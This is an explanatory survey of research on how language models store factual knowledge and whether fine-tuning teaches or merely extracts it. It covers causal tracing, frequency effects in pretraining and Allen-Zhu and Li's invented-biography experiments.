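# How fine-tuning teaches facts to a pretrained language model or extracts facts it already holds

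## What it means to teach or extract a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and along the way it stores a great many facts about the world. It does not state all of them on request. A model may complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, Hodgenville in Kentucky, and still fail the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The example comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Much larger models show the same kind of gap: Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could supply 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when the prompt contained the original passage, but could not recall 25–33% from bare questions without working through intermediate steps first. (Their bar for recall is high. A model has to pass four questions per fact,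 and two of those run backwards, from the answer to the subject.)

Further training on questions and answers can get the model to name Hodgenville. The training may have put the fact into the model, or it may have brought out a fact the model already held. The answer is the same either way, but the practical consequences differ a lot. If the model already held the fact, a modest set of examples about other people might be enough to bring it out, along with thousands like it. Otherwise, someone has to supply that fact and every other missing one.

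### Facts, training stages and closed-book questions

Here, a fact is a triple (s, r, a) that links a subject and a relation to an answer, such as (Abraham Lincoln, birthplace, Hodgenville). Many wordings can express the same triple. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) represents this with a formatting function, which turns a triple into a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. One function, g_pre, produces the prose of books and articles, and another, g_down, produces a question followed by its answer. In the Lincoln example, the model has learned the g_pre string but can't complete the g_down string, although both express the same triple.

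Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model better predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here usually prompts paired with target answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the model computes with W + BA. With d = 768 and a rank r of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers and keeps 589,824 frozen. The frozen weights still hold whatever pretraining stored in them, but the additions can change how the model uses it.

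Closed-book question answering means answering from the model's weights alone, with no document to consult. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, comparing the model to a student who has to memorise the material before an exam. They fine-tuned versions of the T5 model on question sets without the accompanying documents. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for the smallest version (220 million weights) to 50.1% for the largest (11 billion). They then pretrained the largest version further by having it fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. After fine-tuning on the same questions as before, it scored 60.5%. The ten-point gain came from a change in pretraining, which is decent evidence that fine-tuning was drawing on information pretraining had left in the weights.

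### How a transformer recalls a fact

Roberts and colleagues describe the model as "looking up" information in its weights. Later work has tried to find out how it does this.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a position take in information from earlier positions, with a score for each that sets how much it takes. The feed-forward part (also called an MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector:

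x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is what attention contributes, and m is what the feed-forward part contributes. These intermediate values, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", it therefore has to predict "Apple" from the vector at "by", three words after the company's name ends. Only attention can carry information from one position to another.

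In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they call causal tracing to look for the activations that matter most. The method runs the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times.

1. In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of "The Space Needle", and the prediction suffers.
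3. In the last run they keep the noise but put back a single clean activation, at one position and one layer. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation was carrying something important.

Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately at that token, the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers act as a store that takes in a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. To test this, they tried changing what was stored. A small, calculated change to one feed-forward matrix could make the model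 place the Space Needle in Paris, and on a benchmark of 10,000 such edits the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the information the rest of the way to the answer. They disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights) and measured the effect on about 1,200 correct predictions from each model. They describe recall as a process with three steps.

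- **The subject's vector fills up.** In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward parts load the last token of the subject with associated material. For "Iron Man", the vector late in GPT-2 pointed to tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off early feed-forward parts cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
- **The relation reaches the last position.** Blocking the last position's access to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
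- **Attention draws out the answer.** Somewhat later in the stack, the last position attends to the enriched subject and takes the one property that the relation calls for. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The last step selects the answer from many candidates. At the point of extraction, the right answer ranked, on average, about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to, but it ranked first in attention's output.

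It is less clear where a model stores the link between subject and answer. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention component already contained the mapping from subject to answer, so feed-forward parts are not the only place it is stored. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models built on the Qwen architecture keep factual associations more in attention than in feed-forward parts. But *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, with the feed-forward effect most distinct in layers 3 to 10. Peter Hase and others complicate the tracing results by showing that editing weights well away from where tracing locates a fact can still change that fact. Geva and colleagues cite this finding as a motivation for their own work.

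The account also covers only successful recall, because Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Even among these, attention never ranked the answer first at any layer in about a third of the GPT-2 prompts. Still, the account shows how the Lincoln failure could happen. Lincoln's vector may accumulate the right information, including Hodgenville, while the unfamiliar question fails to make the last position extract the birthplace.

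### Extraction, teaching and suppression

Fine-tuning can extract, teach or suppress a fact. In **extraction**, also called "elicitation", the model starts to state a fact that it had already stored during pretraining. In **teaching**, also called "knowledge injection", the model stores a fact that it did not hold before. In **suppression**, the model stops stating a fact that remains in its weights.

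Teaching, extraction and suppression correspond roughly to the steps of recall. Teaching has to create a new link between subject and answer. Extraction can leave existing links alone and change what the last position retrieves from the subject, while suppression damages that retrieval. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a single-layer transformer, a shift in attention can be enough to hide a stored fact. A lower score after fine-tuning could mean that facts were suppressed or that they were overwritten. For example, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning on requests and good responses, made models worse at recalling facts, but that result alone does not establish suppression.

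Rising scores are just as hard to interpret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that neither accuracy nor the usual training curves cleanly separate a model that is surfacing old structure from one that is acquiring new structure. If the fine-tuning data contained the Lincoln question and its answer, the model might reply correctly afterwards because it already held the fact or because it learned the fact from that data.

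### Testing on held-out facts

Testing on facts that the fine-tuning data left out avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and then asked about the other half. If the people were real, like Lincoln, nobody could be sure that the pretraining text didn't already contain the test questions. The answers about the other half appeared only in the biographies, so fine-tuning cannot have taught them. At most, it taught something that carries over from one person to another.

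A made-up example shows why that "something" needs care. A model reads the biographies of 100 invented people in pretraining. Their birth cities were drawn at random, with some cities more likely than others, and 30% of the people come from New York. The model is then fine-tuned on the birth cities of 50 of them. The comparison group is 50 other people whose biographies the model never saw, 30% of whom also come from New York.

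| Group of 50 people | Biography in pretraining | Question in fine-tuning | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | yes | yes | 0 | 50 |
| Held-out | yes | no | 0 | 40 |
| Strangers | no | no | 0 | 15 |

The 50 out of 50 in the top row is almost no evidence of extraction, since the model could have memorised those answers during fine-tuning. The 40 correct answers in the held-out row represent fewer than 40 extracted facts, for two reasons.

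One is guessing the most common answer. The model cannot recall anything about the strangers, yet it gets 15 of them right by answering "New York" every time. If it recalls the cities of k of the 50 held-out people and answers "New York" for the rest, its expected score is k + 0.3 × (50 − k), which equals 40 when k is about 36.

The other is the answer format. Before fine-tuning, the model may have responded to a question with another question, or with a paragraph that had the right city somewhere in the middle, and a scorer that accepts only the bare city name would give it zero. Suppose a more lenient scorer finds that the model had already recalled 12 of the cities in its old responses. Then fine-tuning made about 24 facts newly available and changed only the format of the other 12. Those 12 could also count as extraction, since the answers came from the weights, but a few worked examples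 in the prompt might have fixed the format too. Strict scoring also distorts real results. Roberts and colleagues read 150 T5 answers that their automatic scorer had rejected and found that 20 were right but worded differently, and that for another 20 the answer key did not list all the correct answers.

With real facts, guessing can be subtler than answering "New York". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, worked with BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a few vectors in the prompt, using up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test. Accuracy on the 34,039 test facts rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. Some of the additional correct answers could have been guesses based on patterns in the training facts, rather than facts BERT already held. Always giving the most common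 answer in the training facts scored 17.3% without a language model, and a simple word-counting classifier that saw only the subject's name scored 24.6%. The classifier relied on patterns such as that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Trained prompts even produced some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random weights, which held no facts.

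Zhong and colleagues then labelled a test fact "easy" if the word-counting classifier got it right, or if a copy of BERT with some or all of its pretrained knowledge wiped could learn to predict it from the training facts. They labelled the rest "hard". The trained prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. Most of the improvement was therefore on facts that could be guessed. The smaller improvement on hard facts is better evidence of extraction, though they concede that some subtler pattern may have helped there too.

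A gain on held-out facts, once guessing and format are ruled out, is good evidence that the facts were already in the weights. But the lack of a gain does not show that they were missing, because the fine-tuning may have failed to bring them out. Showing that fine-tuning taught new facts requires facts that were not in the pretraining data and questions worded differently from the fine-tuning data. In one of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer got GPT-2 XL to produce 99.6% of the new answers in the trained wording, but only 47.2% in a paraphrase.

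### The view that fine-tuning adds no knowledge

For some years the common assumption has been that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and fine-tuning only shapes how the model uses it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of this view in *LIMA*. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. A thousand examples can't contain much of what such a model needs to know, so the rest must have come from pretraining.

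That inference seems right about how much fine-tuning needs to add to make a pleasant assistant, but it is little evidence of how much fine-tuning could add. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the tests behind the hypothesis mostly measured conversational style, and examines whether a model can learn facts from after its pretraining data ends. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had properly defined "knowledge", so supporters relied on quite different observations: that a few examples suffice, that changing a few weights suffices, or that a model can adapt with no training at all.

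*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls this view dominant, and warns that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes false answers more common. The view combines two claims. The weaker claim is that most of the facts a fine-tuned model can state come from pretraining, which the T5 and LIMA results both support. The stronger claim is that fine-tuning cannot add facts, or cannot do so without damage. Testing it requires fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks, then checking whether it has learned them and whether it can still state the facts it could before.

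## How often a fact appears in pretraining and how firmly it is stored

Fine-tuning can only extract facts that pretraining has already stored, and some facts appear in pretraining text far more often than others. Lincoln's birthplace appears in a great many documents, while a minor poet's may appear in only one. To study the effect of frequency, several groups have added invented facts to the pretraining data at controlled frequencies and tracked what the model learns.

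### How exposures add up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) worked with OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They resumed pretraining from some of these intermediate versions and added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. GPT-4 wrote 120 of these passages. Each came with 15 test sentences whose last words the model had to predict. Five were copied from the passage, five paraphrased those sentences, and five required combining several statements in the passage.

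Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 training steps. (A step is one update of the weights, here based on about 4 million tokens.) Another forty appeared just as often but in a new paraphrase each time, and the last forty appeared only once.

After each exposure, the probability of the right ending rose within a few dozen steps, then fell as training continued on other text. The next exposure added to what remained of the gain. The probability rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several statements. When the passage was reworded for each exposure, the gap between copied and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared.

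The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter model. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion, so more pretraining apparently doesn't make a model absorb facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that more pretraining helps because it exposes the model to more facts, more often.

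They measured forgetting as R, the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. R fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

For copied sentences from the identical passages, the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of the gain (a ≈ 0.25) each time the number of steps grew tenfold.

A made-up example shows why the interval between exposures matters so much. An answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each exposure doubles it. Each doubling then fades separately, so that the share left after t steps is 1 − 0.25 × log₁₀ t. Half of it remains after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000, and nothing after 10,000. One fact comes up every 100 steps and another every 10,000. Just before the next exposure, their probabilities are:

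| Exposures so far | Fact seen every 100 steps | Fact seen every 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | about 1,460 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

After ten exposures, the first fact retains a gain equivalent to 3.4 of the ten doublings. For the second fact, the gain from each exposure disappears before the next, so even 100 exposures produce no lasting gain.

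Chang and colleagues define the "learnability threshold" as the interval between exposures to a fact beyond which the model accumulates nothing. For the copied sentences above, their fitted line reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. They extrapolated that figure from only about 1,500 steps of observed decay. They expect the real threshold to differ between kinds of fact. They measured only probabilities and did not check whether the model would give the right answer when asked.

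Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested this in *Train Once, Answer All*. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-weight model from scratch and let an algorithm control how often some invented facts appeared. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to those facts and adjusted their frequency in the upcoming data. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found the same spike and partial forgetting for ordinary batches of training text.

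If retention depends on the interval between exposures, the same number of exposures should have less effect in a larger training set. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The same copies are on average five times as far apart in the larger set. Models memorised a text better when its copies made up a larger share of the training set.

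### Why individual facts come late

The OLMo copies had all been trained on at least 168 billion tokens before they were given an invented fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage, when a model cannot yet store facts about individuals. They trained small transformers with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, adapted from those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. For each person, they held out 5 of the 25 sentence patterns per attribute for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorizing sentences word for word.

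Learning went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned general statistics, such as which cities can follow "was born in". It then performed as well as possible without knowing anything about individual people, which for birthplaces meant choosing among 800 cities. Next, its performance stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data. After this plateau, the model began to link particular people to their attributes.

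Zucchet and colleagues argue that during the plateau the model is building the attention patterns it needs to recall facts. The position that predicts the answer has to take information from the position of the name, as in the account by Geva and colleagues. Until it does, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name, where the feed-forward layers would have to store the link between the name and the answer.

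They tested this by transplanting one model's attention scores, or attention patterns, into another.

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various points.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights.
3. For every training text, they ran a saved copy alongside the new model and gave the new model the copy's attention patterns in place of its own. The new model could still learn everything else.

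When the new model used the reference model's attention patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from within the plateau also helped, and later ones helped more. But patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, at the expense of the name.

Changing only the attention removes the delay, which is good evidence that the missing attention slows learning. The experiment doesn't rule out a second cause, though. A model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that a birthplace belongs to that person, and in a larger population those biographies are further apart. This fits well with the plateau growing almost in proportion to the population. The plateau also appeared in a recurrent model, which passes information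 along the text without attention, so the bottleneck seems to be the connection from the answer back to the name, whichever part of the network provides it.

The frequency of other facts matters too. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the model could build the route on the common names and reuse it for the rest. However, the model then learned more slowly about the rare people after the plateau. Training first on a small group and then on everyone shortened the plateau without this later slowdown, and the models ended up storing more. These results come from very small models trained only on biographies. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that large models go through similar plateaus on ordinary text.

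### How well frequency predicts recall

For real facts, researchers have to estimate frequency by searching the pretraining data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this early and on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 such documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

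Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on rare facts, because people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of document count directly by pretraining a model of 4.8 billion weights, deleting every document that matched a sample of questions, and pretraining it again on what was left. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model had already failed most of them.

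*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed this relationship through pretraining by testing successive versions of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's chance of recalling it was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens, and it was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion.

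Frequency predicts whether a model will recall an individual fact much less reliably than these correlations suggest. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents classified 82% of the facts correctly. Since the model recalled about 80% of the English facts anyway, predicting that it would recall every fact would have done nearly as well.

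In other languages, the model recalled many facts that fell below the cutoff, 209 of them in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, in which the same facts are common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal vectors for questions about rare facts were closer to those for the English versions when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. However, many of the recalled facts concern continents and religions, where there are few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses.

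### Timing and the way a text names things

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) pretrained 12 models for studying such exceptions. The models have up to 1 billion weights and were trained on Wikipedia, after the researchers had labelled its text with the people, places and things that each phrase refers to. The labels cover indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and distinguish the football team from the city of Buffalo. For any fact, the researchers can look up which training steps included a passage that mentions both the subject and the answer.

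The largest model was tested every 20,000 steps. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong at one test and right at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. As expected, the model learned frequent facts more often, but it also learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1–10 passages. It forgot frequent facts more often too, including 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model can only forget facts it has learned, and it learns more of the frequent ones.

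Even when facts appeared equally often, timing affected how well the model learned them. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the learning rate, which scales each weight update, was then at its lowest. One possible reason is that a lower learning rate also slows forgetting, as Chang and colleagues found. The best period also varied by relation. The model learned facts about countries best in the last period and facts about religion best in the one before. Wei and colleagues also found that timing mattered in models that received the inserted texts during only one part of pretraining. Those models could forget the texts without continued exposure.

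The other factor is how a passage refers to its subject and answer. "Donald Trump" names a person, while "he" or "the 47th president" requires the model to infer who is meant. Among facts with more than 10 shared passages, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat higher proportion of passages that named both subject and answer. The difference was clearest for facts with more than 1,000 passages. The rarest facts showed no difference because all their passages used explicit names. This is only a correlation. To test whether explicit names improve recall, Gottesman and colleagues propose replacing indirect mentions with names in the training text.

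### What frequency measures miss

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so researchers often estimate a fact's frequency from its subject's popularity, usually measured by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are the same for every fact about a subject, so they cannot separate a well-known fact about Lincoln, such as his birthplace, from an obscure one, such as the name of his dentist. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures, the number of passages that mention the subject and answer together tracked accuracy better than page views or passage counts for the subject alone or the answer alone. Salience, discussed in a later section, is how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer. It also depends on the subject and answer appearing together, and Ghosal and colleagues prove a link between salience and frequency in a simplified model.

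Counting passages that mention both entities only approximates how often a fact appears, because a text can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

A count also doesn't distinguish 100 copies of one sentence from 100 different sentences that state the same fact. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, repeating identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing them, but those gains faded faster, and both methods ended up at a similar level. The difference in forgetting was modest and not entirely consistent. In the copy of OLMo-7B trained on the most text, the gains on combined statements faded faster with paraphrases.

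Repetition can also improve a model's predictions of a text without improving its answers. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* describes such a case in further pretraining with LoRA.

 

That paper, from 2026, followed a Llama model with 1 billion weights through 100 passes over the same documents. The model's predictions of the text kept improving before levelling off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

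*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3-4B, which learned twenty facts one after another through LoRA. In 54 cases, the model had trained on a single repeated statement of a fact and by the end could no longer answer any test question about it. Yet the statement had typically kept 69% of its gain in likelihood. Varying a fact's wording made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. Retention depended more on whether later facts were taught with repeated or varied wording.

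## Why varied wording and early questions make stored facts extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and found that these models, too, could predict a text without being able to answer questions about it. They mostly prevented this by changing the pretraining data. In some runs they stated the same facts in several wordings and orders, and in others they mixed questions in with the biographies from the start. Without either change, no fine-tuning method they tried could recover more than a small share of the facts.

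### The biography experiment

A program gave every invented person a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. It drew the first five independently and at random, from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The work city is always the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote six sentences about each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the attributes come in the same order for everyone, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

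The biography of one of these people starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The next five sentences refer to her as "she" and give her birth city (Princeton), university (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work city (Menlo Park).

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million weights from scratch on only these biographies. After about 540 passes through the data, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on all six questions (such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") about half of the people and tested it on the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

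The model averaged 9.7% on the held-out people. Full fine-tuning made it nearly perfect on the half whose questions it was trained on, so it had memorised 100,000 biographies and 300,000 answers without learning to use a biography to answer a question. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scored only slightly higher.

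Birth dates were an exception, with 33% correct. The other five attributes averaged about 5%, and some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since always answering "New York" gets 13.7% of the work cities right. A guessed birth date is almost never right, so the 33% must come from real extraction. The birth date is also the only attribute that comes straight after the name.

### Rewording and reordering the biographies

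If the position after the name matters, reordering the sentences should help. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained more models on versions of the data that differed only in how many biographies each person had and whether the wording or sentence order varied.

| Biographies per person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
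| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The models with five biographies per person trained for the same number of steps as those with one, so they saw each version roughly 108 times instead of 540. The improvement therefore comes from the variety, not from extra exposure to the facts.

Reordering alone helped more than rewording alone, which is a little surprising because rewording seems closer to what a question does to a sentence. Translating the biographies into French, another way of varying the sentences, raised accuracy to about 40%. But a random order slightly lowered accuracy when each person had only one biography, so the benefit depends on training the model on the same person's facts in more than one order.

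### What the model can tell from a name

To find out why order matters so much, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Their method, "position probing," trains small classifiers, called probes, to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations.

1. They feed a biography into the pretrained model and keep its weights fixed, apart from a small adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens.
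2. They take the vector from the last layer at six places in the text, one just before each attribute.
3. At each place, they train a linear classifier (one that only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector) to predict each attribute that is still to come.

In Anya's biography, one of these places is the word "on" in "was born on", where the model has read her name but none of her attributes. If a probe can already predict "Meta" there, the model connects her name directly with her employer. If the probe succeeds only much later, the model may be working out the employer from her birth date, birth city, university and major.

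With one fixed biography per person, the probe at "on" predicted the birth month perfectly but the birth city only 5.9% of the time. Just before "Princeton", after the birth date, it predicted the city 100% of the time. The same thing happened with later attributes. Just before "Communications", after Anya's birth date, birth city and university, a probe for the employer was right 2.4% of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer. One sentence later, just before "Meta", it was right 99.5% of the time.

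The table shows how often the probes predicted the first token of each attribute. "One attribute earlier" means just before the previous attribute in the biography.

| Attribute | Most common answer | One biography: one attribute earlier | One biography: just before it | Five reworded, reordered biographies: before any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 2.5% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
| University | 37.0% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
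| Major | 4.0% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Work city | 14.8% | 69.1% | 100% | 99.8% |

(The university figures start high because so many names begin with "University". The work city does well one attribute earlier because the model is about to write the employer's name there, and the employer determines the city.)

During pretraining, the model can use all the preceding text to predict "Meta". When Anya has only one biography, that text never changes, so a link from "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT" to "Meta" predicts the next token as well as a link from "Anya Briar Forger" does. But a question about her employer contains only her name. If the model has linked the employer to the date and the university instead, the question lacks the cues the model needs.

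Across five versions in different orders, "Meta" sometimes directly follows the university, sometimes the birth city, and sometimes the name. The name is the only cue present every time. This also fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, since attention can't take "Meta" from the vector for "Forger" unless pretraining put it there.

The versions in between support this explanation. With five wordings in the fixed order, a probe given only the name could predict the birth city in 44.6% of cases and the major in 42.0%, but the employer, which comes near the end, in only 5.5%. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the order fixed but replaced every "she" with the full name, the figure for the employer rose to 98.1%. Having the name close to every attribute was enough to link them.

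When each person had one biography with the attributes in random order, the probe at the first position in the text predicted the birth city correctly 19.2% of the time. The birth city comes first in one biography out of six, so the expected score would be about 19% if the model linked only the first attribute to the name and the probe guessed the rest. Random order therefore changed which attribute the model linked to each name, but the model still relied on earlier attributes. Fine-tuning may have done even worse here than with the fixed order because no single attribute followed the name often enough for the model to learn how to extract it.

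Any two facts that always appear in the same order can cause this problem. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences but kept them in pairs, with birth date always before birth city, university before major, and employer before work city. Probes could recover the second attribute of a pair much more easily once the model had read the first. More varied biographies reduced this effect but did not remove it. Real biographies also tend to present facts in a set order, such as date of birth and then place.

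A stricter probe gives the model only a person's name. Across datasets, the probe's accuracy correlated closely with the model's question-answering accuracy after fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can extract an attribute if pretraining has linked it to the name, but may never be able to otherwise. A linear probe could miss a link stored in a more complicated form, which would weaken this conclusion. To check for this, they also ran the position probes with small LoRA changes inside the model and found no significant improvement.

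A model trained to fill in missing words, as BERT is, also had trouble, even though it could see the whole biography and a GPT-style model predicts each attribute only from the text before it. The BERT-style model did well only on birth dates and majors. For most other attributes, the easiest cue for a missing word was the word beside it, such as "WA" for "Bellevue", so the model again had little need to use the name.

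### How some people's biographies help others

Because most developers can't rewrite everything they train on, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied biographies of some people would help a model answer questions about others. They added 100,000 new people, called celebrities, each with five reworded and reordered biographies. The original 100,000 people each kept a single biography with its sentences in random order. They trained the model on both groups together, then fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only.

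Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed and the fine-tuning data contained no questions about them. It also rose, from 10.0% to 76.3%, when a Llama model wrote the biographies in less regular text, with one for each original person and five for each celebrity. Probes showed that the trained model now linked the original people's attributes more directly to their names.

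So varied text seems to teach the model a way of storing facts that it also uses for people it has read only one biography of. Zucchet and colleagues' small models also seemed to reuse for rare names what they had learned from common ones. Real models can get this variety from existing text, because many well-known people already have pages about them in many wordings.

The benefit depends on how similar the texts are. The gain was smaller when the celebrities' sentences came in random orders but the original people's came in the fixed order. When half of the pretraining text came from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies, the model's English improved, but it still could not answer questions about the invented people. Wikipedia contains many real biographies, so the texts may have to be fairly similar to help.

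### Mixing questions with biographies from the start

Like varied biographies, questions force the model to use the person's name, because a question contains little else. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call "mixed training", the model trains from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 people and questions about half of them, in random order, with no separate fine-tuning stage. With one fixed biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came afterwards. With biographies written by Llama, the figure was 77.7%. Adding varied biographies to mixed training made little difference.

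They tracked the model's accuracy on biographies and questions during training, separately for the people with questions and the people without. The scores rose in this order:

1. The model first learned to answer the training questions.
2. Its predictions in the biographies of the same people improved next.
3. After a considerable delay, it learned the biographies of everyone else.
4. Only then did it start to answer questions about them.

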